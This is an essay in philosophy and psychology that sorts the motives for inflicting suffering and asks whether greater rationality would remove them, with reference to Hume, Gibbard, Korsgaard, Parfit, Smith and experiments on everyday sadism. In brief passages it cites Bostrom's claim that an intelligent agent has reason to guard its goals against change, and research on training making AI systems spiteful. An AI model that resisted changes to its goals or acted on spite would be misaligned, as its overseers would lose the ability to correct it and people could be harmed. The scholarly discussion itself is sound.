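# Motives for inflicting suffering, and which of them greater rationality would remove

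## What is the difference between wanting suffering and using it?

People and institutions inflict suffering for different reasons. A torturer may enjoy it, a judge may think that a prisoner deserves pain, a mine owner may not care what the dust does to the miners, and a government may want to frighten its opponents. Philosophers, game theorists and psychologists have mostly studied these motives separately, using overlapping terms. All of these fields touch on whether a more intelligent and more rational agent would inflict less suffering, and the answer could well depend on the motive. A ruler who tortures only to keep order has a reason to stop on learning that torture does not keep order, but a ruler who tortures for pleasure can ignore that finding.

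A person wants suffering intrinsically if they want it for its own sake, and would still want it if nothing further came of it. They want it instrumentally if they want it only as a means to something else, and would stop wanting it if it no longer worked or an easier means appeared. A person can want another's pain intrinsically without believing that the pain has what philosophers call intrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains this as the value that something has "in itself".

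### One flogging, seven motives

Suppose that a ruler has a captured rebel flogged. If she wants him to suffer for its own sake, whatever he has done, her motive is sadism. *The Intrinsic Appeal of Evil* (Baumeister and Campbell, 1999) describes sadism as taking pleasure directly from the victim's suffering, which is closer to ordinary usage. But someone can badly want another person to suffer and get little pleasure from it, so the desire is a safer criterion for sadism than the pleasure. A spiteful ruler wants the rebel's preferences frustrated for its own sake, even if this leaves her worse off, and pain is only one way of frustrating them. Retribution is wanting wrongdoers to suffer because they deserve it, apart from any later benefit.

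Sadism, spite and retribution are intrinsic motives, while deterrence, coercion and signalling are instrumental. Deterrence means discouraging an act by the prospect of suffering, as when the ruler flogs the rebel so that other people won't rebel. Coercion means extracting a concession by threatening suffering. If the rebel's brothers still hold a fort, the ruler might tell them that the flogging will resume every morning until they open the gate. Signalling means inflicting suffering to show an audience something about oneself, such as resolve, power or loyalty. The ruler might flog the rebel so that a visiting ambassador will go home and report how tough she is.

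Indifference, by contrast, is the absence of a wish. The indifferent ruler gives the rebel's suffering no weight, so she causes it whenever it comes with something she wants. If the prison is full and the law sends prisoners home after a flogging, she orders him flogged to free a cell. His pain neither serves her purpose nor holds her back.

Four changes to the story help to tell these motives apart, provided that each one leaves everything else as it was:

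- **Secrecy.** Nobody outside the room will ever hear of the flogging.
- **Innocence.** The ruler discovers that the prisoner took no part in the revolt. Everyone else still thinks he did.
- **Numbness.** The prisoner feels no pain under the lash, though he hates being there. Only he and the ruler know.
- **A fine.** A fine would achieve everything that the flogging achieves apart from the prisoner's suffering, with slightly less trouble.

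| Motive | Secrecy | Innocence | Numbness | A fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadism | goes on | goes on | stops | goes on |
| Spite | goes on | goes on | goes on | goes on |
| Retribution | goes on | stops | usually stops | goes on, unless a fine is what he deserves |
| Indifference | goes on | goes on | goes on | stops |
| Deterrence | stops | goes on | goes on | stops |
| Coercion | stops | goes on | goes on | stops |
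| Signalling | stops | goes on | goes on | stops |

Deterrence works through the pain that other people expect, which explains its entry in the numbness column. The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham made this central to his account of punishment in *The Rationale of Punishment*. He distinguished real punishment, the suffering that the offender undergoes, from apparent punishment, the suffering that a tempted onlooker imagines. Real punishment does the harm, and apparent punishment brings the benefit. If hanging a man in effigy frightened people equally well, Bentham wrote, "it would be folly or cruelty ever to hang a man in person". Secret punishment does the full harm and brings almost no benefit.

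Bentham allowed that even secret punishment could have a small benefit, by disabling or reforming the offender, and a similar exception applies to the table. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* separates general deterrence, which aims at the public, from specific deterrence, which aims at the offender. If the ruler only wants this one man never to rebel again, she can flog him in secret, but the flogging may not deter him if he feels nothing. The same exception applies to coercion when she wants something from the prisoner himself, such as the names of his friends. So before applying the tests, one has to ask whose behaviour the suffering is meant to change.

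Deterrence, coercion and signalling have identical rows, so we need other questions to tell them apart. If the brothers open the gate, a ruler who whips to coerce them stops, while one who whips to deter still has a public to frighten. If the whole population is loyal and only the ambassador is watching, the ruler has no one to deter but can still send him a signal. The fine is also a much less plausible substitute in that case, because the harshness itself may be what impresses the ambassador.

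A retributive ruler will not flog a man she knows to be innocent, but a ruler who cares only about deterrence will if the crowd believes he is guilty. Retributivists have long raised this objection to theories that justify punishment purely by its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) describes retributive justice as a combination of three principles: wrongdoers deserve proportionate punishment, giving it to them is good in itself, and nobody may intentionally punish the innocent or punish the guilty disproportionately.

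The same entry retells a case from the legal philosopher Michael Moore that reverses the secrecy test. A judge is sentencing a rapist whom an illness has since left unable to rape again. The judge could send him to live pleasantly on a tropical island, provided he regularly puts on prison clothes and is filmed for online videos meant to convince the public that he is serving hard time. This would deter others as well as real prison would, and he is no danger to anyone. Many people still feel that there is some reason to treat him more harshly, and that reason can't be deterrence.

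Someone who wants retribution would usually stop if the wrongdoer became numb, but not always, because retributivists disagree about what wrongdoers deserve. The legal scholar Adam Kolber argues that the severity of a punishment depends partly on how unpleasant the person finds it. Andrew von Hirsch and Andrew Ashworth answer that severity depends on how much the punishment interferes with interests that people generally share, such as freedom of movement and privacy. On their view, a painless punishment could still be a real punishment.

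The difference between spite and sadism is clearest with a different prisoner, one who wants to be a martyr and is glad of his suffering under the lash. His suffering satisfies the sadist but not the purely spiteful ruler, who might send him home unharmed just to annoy him. Neither ruler wants the lashes for their own sake. The sadist would accept a fine instead if it made the prisoner equally wretched, and the spiteful ruler would accept one if the prisoner minded it as much.

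The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that taxes burden people without being intended to, and that it would be better if a state could raise the same money painlessly. A ruler indifferent to suffering would see no advantage in the painlessness. If fining people were slightly more trouble than flogging them, she would keep flogging them, whereas a ruler who regretted the pain would accept some extra trouble to avoid it. A ruler who flogs to deter may likewise regret the pain or give it no weight, so indifference can accompany any of the instrumental motives.

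Observers can easily mistake indifference for sadism. Psychopaths have no qualms about hurting others, but their aggression usually has a purpose, according to *Everyday Sadism*, a report from the Association for Psychological Science. The report covers laboratory work in which Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) looked for people who hurt others without a purpose.

### Other ways of drawing the lines

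The best-known psychological classification is Roy Baumeister's. In *Evil*, he took the perpetrator's point of view and asked how ordinary people come to beat their wives or torture prisoners. His four root causes are the desire for material gain, threatened egotism, idealism and sadistic pleasure, with a breakdown of self-control as the immediate cause.

Threatened egotism is a very favourable opinion of oneself that some person or circumstance has called into question. In *The Dark Side of High Self-Esteem*, Baumeister, Smart and Boden (1996) reviewed research on aggression and crime and concluded that threatened egotism is the most common source of violence, and that only a minority of violence is a rational attempt to gain or protect material rewards. This doesn't mean that most violent people want suffering for its own sake, because violence meant to frighten off a rival or impress an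 ally is also instrumental, even when it brings no material reward.

Baumeister's roots are causes, and one cause can produce several of the motives in the table. Suppose the rebel called the ruler a coward in the market square. Baumeister, Smart and Boden suggest that she turns her anger on him to avoid thinking less of herself. The flogging is then a means of protecting her self-esteem, and a sufficiently abject apology might serve the same purpose. Yet Baumeister and Campbell list threatened egotism, along with sadism and thrill-seeking, among the sources of *intrinsic* satisfaction in violence. They may be right about how the violence feels, but whether she would accept an apology instead is a better indication of what would end it. Idealism can also produce either kind of motive. A ruler who thinks the rebel an enemy of God may want him to suffer because he deserves it, or may regret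 his suffering but think it necessary to save the realm. Indifference has no root of its own in the scheme. It is most apparent in thrill-seeking, where, Baumeister and Campbell observe, the harm is often unintended.

Writers on the risk of very large future suffering tend to use wider categories. One broad definition from that literature counts as sadism any preference for more suffering as an end in itself, even if it applies only in some contexts and involves no pleasure. This includes someone who wants a murderer to suffer because he deserves it, but not a bullfight spectator who admires the matador and feels nothing for the bull.

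Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton treat spite similarly in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023). They write about AI systems, including how training might make them spiteful, but their definition fits any agent. An agent is spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate the preferences of others. An agent that punishes for instrumental reasons falls outside the definition. Their three examples are generalized spite, which is directed at everyone; vengefulness or retributivism, directed at those who seem to have wronged the agent or broken a norm; and group-specific spite, directed at members of some group. The ruler shows group-specific spite if he has the rebel flogged for being a hillman and would lose interest on learning that the rebel grew up in the capital. The paper focuses on preferences rather than pain because it is concerned with conflict.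 If a war destroys what both sides have, a spiteful agent minds less than an ordinary one because the other side's loss partly compensates for its own, so it has less reason to settle.

Both of these definitions include retribution in the larger class. There is a good case for that if the worry is how much suffering someone might cause, since retribution isn't always moderate. Macé and colleagues point to belief systems that condemn sinners to eternal torment. But if the question is what greater rationality would do to a motive, sadism and retribution need separate treatment. The retributive ruler's wish depends on his beliefs that this man rebelled, that he was responsible for it, that rebellion deserves this many lashes, and that desert is a reason to make anyone suffer at all. Evidence bears on some of these beliefs and philosophical argument on the others. The sadist's wish doesn't depend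 on any of them. Retribution, at least on the standard account, also has an upper limit, so a ruler who continues past the deserved number of lashes has some further motive.

Revenge doesn't fit neatly into either of the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on retributive justice, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished revenge from retribution in several ways, including that revenge is personal and that it involves pleasure in another's suffering. The claim about pleasure seems too strong, since a person can take revenge joylessly, out of duty to a dead brother. The claim that revenge is personal holds up better, because a vengeful ruler would feel cheated if a foreign court punished the rebel, while a retributive ruler should be content.

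### Mixed motives and evolved motives

Real floggings rarely have only one motive, and a person can want something intrinsically while also wanting it for other reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, a father wants his child to do well both for the child's own sake and because he would lose sleep otherwise. Similarly, a ruler can enjoy the flogging, think it just and expect it to keep the province quiet.

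This makes the tests harder to interpret. Suppose a ruler has both a retributive and a deterrent motive for flogging a rebel, and either is strong enough to move her alone. She goes on if the flogging is secret, because she still thinks he deserves it. She also goes on if she learns that he is innocent, because she still wants to frighten the crowd. Neither test alone distinguishes her from a sadist. She stops only when the flogging is secret and she knows the man is innocent, whereas a sadist would continue. The opposite mistake is also possible. A ruler who gives up the flogging once it is secret may still have a sadistic wish that is too weak to move her without the public benefit. The tests directly show which motives are enough to produce the act in a given situation.

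A person can want something for its own sake even though the desire evolved because it was useful. A taste for sweet things probably helped our ancestors find energy, but a child who wants a biscuit isn't thinking about energy. Vengefulness may have a similar history. If people know that someone will retaliate no matter the consequences, they have a reason to leave that person alone, so a disposition to retaliate can spread because it deters. Macé and colleagues cite indirect evolutionary game theory, which models this in two layers. Within a lifetime, each agent does whatever best satisfies its own preferences. Across generations, selection favours the preferences whose owners have more offspring. Deterrence can then explain why the preference for retaliation exists, even if deterrence isn't something the agent wants.

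Some evidence suggests that human vengefulness works like this. According to a 2019 review by Joshua Jackson and colleagues, people mention deterrence when asked to justify revenge, but in experimental games they also take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. Macé and colleagues, who draw on this review, suggest that vengefulness may have evolved to deter and now occurs even where it cannot, or that it may have evolved partly for some other reason.

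A motive can differ from the function it evolved to serve. An instrumentally rational agent chooses the best means to its own ends, which need not include its ancestors' reproductive success. Suppose an adviser tells a vengeful ruler that a flogging will deter no one because nobody will hear of it. This gives her no reason to call it off, because she wants the victim to suffer and never meant to deter anyone.

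## Can greater rationality change what an agent wants?

The vengeful ruler's adviser could tell her that she is wrong to want the man to suffer at all, which is a more ambitious argument than telling her that the flogging will deter no one. Philosophers disagree about whether reason alone could ever support this argument, and the answer depends a good deal on which of several meanings of "rational" they are using.

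### What "more rational" can mean

Intelligence is the ability to predict, plan and solve problems. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper about the goals advanced AI systems might have, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) treats it as roughly the same as instrumental rationality, which is skill in choosing the means to one's goals. The two usually go together, but a card player who can calculate the odds of every hand may still be unable to stop playing when she is losing.

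True belief is separate from rationality because it depends partly on luck. *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013) retells an example from the decision theorist Martin Peterson. In 1700 King Carl of Sweden and 8,000 troops attacked a Russian army about ten times as large and won because an unexpected blizzard blinded the Russians. Peterson calls the decision to attack right because it turned out well, but irrational because Carl had no good reason to expect victory. A rational decision can also turn out wrong, as when a judge weighs misleading evidence perfectly and hangs an innocent man.

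Reflection means examining one's own ends in light of full information, consistency and argument. A person can be very good at getting what she wants without doing this. Some philosophers believe that certain ends are irrational in themselves. On their view, someone can be well informed, consistent and effective and still fail to respond to reasons that apply to her. Philosophers often call the ability to respond to such reasons substantive rationality.

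### Four ways that rationality can alter cruelty

Greater rationality can correct a false belief behind a cruel motive. A widow wants a man to suffer for killing her husband, then learns that he was in another town that night. She will probably stop wanting him to suffer, although she may be just as vengeful towards the real killer. A sadist who learns that his victim was only pretending to suffer will similarly look for another.

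Rationality also helps people find more effective ways to get what they want. An interrogator who beats prisoners only for information will stop if he discovers that patient conversation gets him more. If he discovers that threatening their children works better than either, he has a reason to do that instead. Finding better methods therefore reduces cruelty only when the less cruel ones work better.

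Thinking clearly can also expose conflicts among a person's ends. A prison guard might enjoy humiliating inmates and also want to be a man his daughter could admire. If he notices that he can't have both, he may stop humiliating inmates, or he may decide that he never cared so much about being admirable. Consistency requires him to resolve the conflict, but either choice would do that. Resolving such conflicts therefore makes people kinder only if their kinder ends are stronger. That is probably true of most people, since few want suffering above everything else.

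Finally, a more rational agent is better at getting what it wants. A bully who can control his temper, wait, flatter his superiors and choose victims whom nobody believes may continue for years, when he might otherwise have lost his job within a week.

The hard case is a sadist with no false beliefs and no conflicting ends. Greater rationality could make him better at cruelty, but it would have nothing to correct in what he wants unless some ends are mistaken in themselves.

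### Hume and the coherent Caligula

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that there is nothing in such a person for reason to correct. We use reason to discover what is true and what effects acts have, but only a passion, such as desire or anger, can move us to act. A passion doesn't represent the world as being a certain way, so it can't be false. Hume concluded that "reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions", and that preferring the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger is not contrary to reason.

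Hume allowed that people loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief or when they choose means that won't work. Strictly, he thought, only the belief is unreasonable, and the passion gives way as soon as the person sees the mistake. That last claim is too optimistic, because people sometimes stay angry with a friend after finding out that the friend did nothing wrong.

Critics dispute the premise that desires represent nothing. Drawing on Judith Jarvis Thomson, Michael Smith (2024) suggests in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* that an intrinsic desire can be correct or incorrect, depending on whether the thing desired is desirable. A sadist's desire could then be mistaken in something like the way a belief can. But someone would still have to show that suffering is undesirable from the sadist's point of view as well as from everyone else's.

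Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, follows Hume in taking ends as given. It represents what an agent wants by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. A rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In an example from *Decision Theory FAQ*, a penniless person can choose between a million dollars for certain and an even chance of three million or nothing. Suppose her utility is 0 for nothing, 1,000 for one million and 1,500 for three million. The certain million has an expected utility of 1,000 and the gamble only 750, so she should take the million. The calculation doesn't determine what her utilities should be, and it would work the same way if they measured how much her neighbours suffer.

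Allan Gibbard (2006), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, explains that the theory requires a person's choices to meet certain conditions of coherence. Someone who meets them acts as if she were maximising expected value on some scale, which need not be a scale of pleasure. These conditions can overturn strong intuitions. In a case Gibbard takes from Richard Zeckhauser, a player must face Russian roulette with a six-chamber pistol but may first pay to remove a bullet. Most people would pay less to remove one of four bullets than to remove the only bullet.

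Yet a player facing four bullets has the same chance of survival, one in three, as a player who must face three bullets and then, if he lives, two more. Removing one of the four bullets raises his chance to one in two, and so does emptying the pistol before the second round of the longer game. Removing one bullet of four should therefore be worth as much as removing both bullets of two, which is surely worth more than removing a single bullet when there is only one. Gibbard accepts the argument but admits that experts dispute it. Even if it works, it shows only that the player's valuations are inconsistent, not how much he should want to live.

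Coherence conditions like these can't rule out sadism. Suppose a saint ranks every prospect by how much others will suffer, and always prefers less suffering. Her preferences are coherent, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. A sadist with the opposite preferences prefers C to B, B to A and C to A. His utility function is hers multiplied by −1, so his preferences are exactly as coherent as hers.

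Gibbard introduced such a character in a 1999 paper, the ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor. This Caligula aims consistently at the suffering of others. Gibbard doesn't think coherence makes his conduct acceptable, and in the 2006 lectures he gives the wrongness of torturing people for fun as an example of a truth almost too clear to state. On his account, judging what someone ought to do is like planning what to do if you were in that person's situation. Judging an act morally wrong is roughly judging that it warrants guilt in the person who did it and resentment from others. So the rest of us can reject Caligula's plan, resent him and try to stop him, even if we can't find a fact he has missed or a contradiction in his thinking.

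Sharon Street holds that an agent's reasons depend on the values it happens to start with and on what follows from them. In a 2009 paper she defended this view for a class of "ideally coherent eccentrics" that includes Caligula. She accepts that if Caligula really is coherent, he has no reason to spare his victims and every reason to torture them. Many philosophers think this conclusion is enough to refute her view.

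Street argues, as part of her defence, that people find it hard to imagine Caligula properly. They picture a human being with friends, fears and affections, and a human sadist nearly always has some other commitment that conflicts with his cruelty. Someone with no such commitments would be more like an intelligent alien. According to a reader's comment on *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (exapologist, 2013), she also separates moral reasons from reasons overall. One can then call Caligula's acts wrong without claiming that he has a reason to stop.

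Street defended the disputed premise, that all reasons depend on the agent's own values, in 2006 with an argument from evolution. Natural selection has strongly influenced what humans value. If truths about value exist independently of us, selection either had nothing to do with them or helped our ancestors to track them. In the first case, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched those truths. Street thinks the second is worse science than the simpler explanation that certain values helped our ancestors to have children. In reply to the comment, exapologist draws a milder lesson from her work, that creatures with the same evolved values share reasons whatever each currently wants. This might give a human sadist a reason to stop that an alien would lack, but only if he has the basic values that most humans have.

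### Cruelty at any level of intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis extends Hume's view to agents far more intelligent than humans. It holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. His examples are artificial minds whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate digits of pi. The thesis equally allows for an artificial mind that wants others to suffer.

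Bostrom admits some exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it gives no reason to think that intelligent sadists or intelligent saints are common.

The claim that extremely intelligent sadists are possible doesn't require Hume to be right about motivation. Suppose that moral facts exist and that nobody can fully understand them without being moved to act on them. An agent might still predict and plan flawlessly while lacking the ability to understand moral facts in that way. This assumes that an agent can have the first ability without the second at every level of intelligence, which is disputed. If nobody could become extremely intelligent without fully understanding moral facts,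 extremely intelligent sadists would be impossible. But it is hard to see why intelligence should bring that understanding. A historian can master the code of honour that once led men to fight duels, and predict exactly who would have challenged whom, without feeling any wish to fight.

Bostrom also argues that an intelligent agent has an instrumental reason to protect its present goals from change, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. For example, if a far-sighted sadist expects that spending a month with his victims' families would make him less cruel, he has a reason to avoid them.

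Bostrom lists exceptions to this too. An agent may want to be a different kind of agent, such as one motivated by compassion. It may also change its goals to reassure potential partners, for example by coming to value keeping its word as an end in itself. Changing its goals could also make its threats credible, though Derek Parfit and David Gauthier disagreed about whether carrying out such threats would be rational.

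### Which desires would survive the facts?

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a way to criticise intrinsic desires using only facts and logic. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", and irrational otherwise. In this treatment, a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable times, and nobody tries to influence him with rewards, prestige or moral language.

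On this view, facts can weaken an intrinsic desire because people acquire many desires by association. A child bitten by one dog may come to fear every dog, and may lose the fear by repeatedly picturing how rarely dogs bite. Some cruelty might fade in the same way. Suppose a man enjoys tormenting foreigners because his father used to laugh when he did it. He may stop enjoying it if he often reminds himself where the pleasure came from, and that his victims are nothing like his father's stories about them.

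Brandt's test is harder to apply to a sadist who enjoys the pain itself. The most relevant fact about his victim is what the pain is like, and he already likes to dwell on that. More vivid exposure to it might eventually horrify him, or it might strengthen his desire. We can't tell whether his desire would pass the test without knowing which would happen. If the desire survived, Brandt would have to count it as rational.

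Smith describes a related requirement that comes from Bernard Williams. A person is open to criticism if she doesn't want something that she would want if she imagined it vividly. Smith interprets this as a demand for consistency between feeling and action, so that someone who is pleased to imagine a thing for its own sake should be disposed to bring it about. Consistency of this kind need not favour kindness. Someone who delights in the thought of torture but has no inclination to carry it out is inconsistent by this standard, and he could become consistent either by losing the pleasure or by gaining the inclination.

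Brandt assumes that if a desire survives exposure to facts, it is rational in a sense that should matter to the person who has it. This premise is disputed, since picturing facts vividly can mislead. Someone who pictures a plane crash in detail every morning may lose all desire to fly, even though every detail is accurate and she knows how safe flying is. Gibbard suggests that ideal conditions for judgment might include "full information vividly taken in and contemplated", but he adds that calling conditions ideal amounts to planning to trust the judgments one makes in them. A sadist who thinks repeated exposure to the facts would merely wear him down can refuse to trust the result.

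Reflection may also have no single result. Joe Carlsmith raises this worry in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, an essay about people who reject independent moral truths but still reason about ethics as if they were looking for them. If the right values are whatever a person would arrive at on reflection, then reflection could lead to any values, even "maximize bricks!", and they would be right because it led there. Two equally cruel people might hear the same arguments in a different order and end up with opposite views about cruelty.

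### Does every agent have to value other people?

Christine Korsgaard tried to show that a coherent Caligula is impossible. Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) starts from the human ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. To answer, a person needs reasons, which come from what Korsgaard calls practical identities, descriptions under which she values herself, such as mother, soldier or friend. She could give up any one of these, but because she is human, she needs some such identity to act for reasons at all. So if she treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, she must value her own humanity.

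The argument then has to show that an agent who values her own humanity must also value everyone else's. Korsgaard claims that reasons, like the meanings of words, are public and can't belong to one person alone. She imagines a tormentor whose victim asks how he would like it if someone did that to him. He realises that he would resent it as well as dislike it, and resenting it means thinking that the other person had a reason to stop, simply because he himself is a human being. Korsgaard's point is that his victim is a human being too, so he has the same reason to stop.

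Gibbard's paper on Caligula was a reply to Korsgaard, and her example of the tormentor shows why Caligula is so hard to argue against. He would dislike being tortured and would fight anyone who tried it, but he need not resent it, because he need not think his torturer had any reason to stop. He can also treat his need for practical identities as a fact about how he works, without valuing it. Korsgaard's conclusion depends on denying both points, and especially on the claim that reasons are public. If she is right, every sadist who acts for reasons has a conflict among his own commitments, and he would discover it if he reflected enough. Otherwise her argument applies only to sadists who are also capable of resentment, though that would still include most human ones.

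### Parfit's Tuesdays

Parfit argued that a desire can be irrational even when it conflicts with nothing else the person wants. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would rather have great suffering on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and when one arrives he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this indifference was irrational because the day of the week is no reason to care less about agony.

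Followers of Hume can try to explain the example without accepting that conclusion. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street by the philosopher Richard Chappell, credits her with the point that if the man's preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict. On Monday he schedules an operation without anaesthetic, and on Tuesday he wishes he hadn't. The fault might lie in that conflict rather than in the indifference itself. If he didn't mind Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays, the conflict would disappear, but so would much of the sense that he is making a terrible mistake. Street holds that someone who could coherently maintain the indifference would have no reason to avoid the pain. Chappell rejects her defence and proposes another reading of the case.

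The coherent sadist has no such conflict over time. He wants others to suffer on Monday and is glad on Tuesday that they did. The charge of arbitrariness also fails against him, because he wants everyone else to suffer, whatever the day and whoever they are. The charge is stronger against a ruler who wants only people born in the hills to suffer, since it is hard to say why being born there should matter. But she could stop being arbitrary by wanting people from the lowlands to suffer too.

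To show that the sadist is irrational, Parfit needs the further premise that the way agony feels gives everyone a reason to want it to stop, no matter who is in pain or what anyone desires. He defended such reasons in *On What Matters* (2011). Many people find the premise obvious about their own pain, but it is more controversial about other people's, and Hume's followers reject it in both cases. If Parfit is right, the coherent sadist is irrational, however well he reasons about everything else. Greater instrumental rationality would not remove his desire to make others suffer.

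### Would fully rational agents agree?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith hoped to reach a similar conclusion without relying on a special kind of fact about reasons. He proposed that a state of affairs is desirable only if every possible agent whose desires were immune to reasoned criticism would want it. Such an agent would have full knowledge of means and ends, and its desires would be suitably general, coherent and unified. Smith expected that as people reasoned better about ethics, their views about what is desirable would converge and their desires would change accordingly.

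He now says this attempt failed. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* he imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each take account of the other's arguments. One ends up a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total benefit, and the other a contractualist, for whom right conduct follows principles that people could reasonably agree to. We would already have to know what is desirable to say which of them started from credible premises, but their agreement was supposed to be how we found out what is desirable. If two people who both want to treat others well may never agree, there is little reason to expect greater rationality to make Caligula want to treat others well too.

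Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of thing have their own standard of success. A good parasite, for example, is good at living off its host. Similarly, a good agent is good at knowing the world and satisfying its desires. An ideal agent would robustly do what it has most reason to do, meaning that it would still do so if circumstances were somewhat different.

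An agent trying to satisfy its desires may later want something else and undo its earlier work, or other agents may interfere. On Hume's view, the agent is safe only if its desires happen to harmonise over time and if other agents want compatible things, are too weak to resist or are too far away to matter. Smith thinks this makes success too fragile. He proposes that ideal agents must also want everyone to have the capacities to acquire knowledge and satisfy desires, and must want not to interfere with anyone's use of them. They may otherwise want whatever they like. The ban on interference doesn't protect desires that can be satisfied only by interfering with others.

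Torture is a clear case of interference, so on this argument the coherent sadist would be a defective agent, however clever he is. But the premise about other people is doubtful. A sadist's plans are safer if everyone else wants not to interfere with him, but his wanting not to interfere with them doesn't make his plans any safer. Smith connects the two by placing ideal agents in a world where all the others are ideal too. A tyrant could reply that he would rather be the exception, and that if his success is fragile he should acquire more power. Smith postpones the argument that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one.

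Even if Smith is right, the wish for others to suffer might not disappear. He notes that especially perverse people can be moved by the very considerations that they know count against an act. He also considers self-control important, by which he means the ability to make oneself do what one believes one has most reason to do. He gives the example of an agent who pinches himself whenever he is about to act irrationally, so that the pain brings his desires back into line. A sadist who accepted the argument might restrain himself in a similar way every day and still enjoy the thought of other people's pain. He would first have to take the argument seriously, and whether real tyrants and torturers ever do is a historical question.

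## Would a more rational agent still enjoy cruelty?

The coherent sadist that philosophers describe may never have existed. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes wrote that he did "not conceive it possible" for any man to enjoy the great harms of others "without other end of his own". He defined cruelty as contempt for other people's calamities and thought it came from feeling secure in one's own fortune, which makes it closer to indifference than to sadism.

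Hobbes described a further end that cruelty might serve. Elsewhere in the book, he wrote that some people take pleasure in "contemplating their own power in the acts of conquest". A conqueror who enjoys the sight of a burning town may be enjoying the proof of his power. If all cruelty were like this, a more rational agent would give it up once it found an easier way to feel powerful.

Some sadists may want suffering for its own sake, though one could also defend Hobbes by saying that every sadist has a further end, his own pleasure. If a pill produced exactly the feeling a torturer gets from his work, a torturer who wanted only the feeling would take it and let his victims go. Another might refuse the pill because it would leave his victims unharmed, and only he wants suffering for its own sake. Psychologists mostly measure pleasure, so they can't easily tell these two men apart in experiments.

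### Insects, noise and hot sauce

In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) offered 71 psychology students a choice of four unpleasant jobs: killing insects, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring the pain of ice water. Students who chose to kill got a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs, in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades, but the machine made a convincing crunch.

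About 27 per cent of the students chose to kill, and the same share chose to help. The students also filled in a questionnaire with items such as "Hurting people is exciting". Those who scored one standard deviation higher had roughly twice the odds of choosing to kill, after adjusting for gender, fear of bugs and related personality traits. Without the adjustment for gender and fear, a link at least as strong as the one observed would turn up by chance about one time in ten if there were no real link.

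Among students with high sadism scores, those who ground up bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who had picked another job. Low scorers reported about the same pleasure whichever job they picked. But because the students chose their own jobs, the high scorers who avoided the grinder may already have been in a worse mood. Buckels and colleagues suggest that these students regretted their choice.

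In a second experiment, another 71 students played a reaction game against someone they believed was in the next room. The winner of each round could blast the loser with noise. The opponent was fictitious and never chose to do so. Some students could blast the opponent immediately, while 39 others first had to count letters in nonsense text, a deliberately tedious task. Students with higher sadism scores did more of this counting (a correlation of 0.40), and Buckels and colleagues conclude that only sadists will work to hurt an innocent person.

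The evidence is weaker than that, because the link between sadism and counting was no longer clear after adjusting for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. Chance alone would produce a link that strong about one time in twelve. Psychopathy also correlated positively with counting (0.22), and a group of 39 is too small to show that the true correlation is zero.

*Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) reports eight studies with 2,255 people. Some participants chose how much harsh noise to play into a stranger's headphones, and others chose how much hot sauce to feed someone who hated spicy food. People with higher sadism scores were more aggressive, and often as aggressive towards innocent strangers as towards people who had insulted them. They also enjoyed being aggressive more, and this enjoyment accounted for much of the link between sadism and aggression.

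David Chester's summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes an experiment that resembles the story of the numb prisoner. The researchers told some participants that the noise they inflicted had given the victim a painful migraine, and told the rest that it had been only a little annoying. Sadistic participants enjoyed themselves more than others did if they thought the victim had suffered, and less than others did if they thought the noise had been only a little annoying.

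This is the best experimental evidence against Hobbes. Boredom can't explain it, because a bored person would have had the same button and noise to play with in either case. Power is harder to exclude, because giving a stranger a migraine proves one's power over them better than mildly annoying them does. Researchers could test this explanation by letting sadistic people demonstrate their power harmlessly, perhaps by making the stranger obey silly orders, and seeing whether they still preferred to cause pain.

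*Disentangling Counter-Empathy* (2025) suggests that pleasure may be a poor measure of the desire to hurt. Participants read descriptions of someone causing emotional harm. Their scores for everyday sadism correlated only 0.13 with feeling good about the harm, but 0.37 with being willing to inflict something similar. These are questionnaire answers, and people may exaggerate what they would do.

Another study complicates Buckels and colleagues' contrast between sadists, who want suffering, and psychopaths, who merely don't mind it. According to PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure*, the people most likely to enjoy cruelty were those with high levels of psychopathy, especially emotional coldness. Perhaps many people would feel some thrill at hurting others if sympathy didn't spoil it.

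### Burning other people's money

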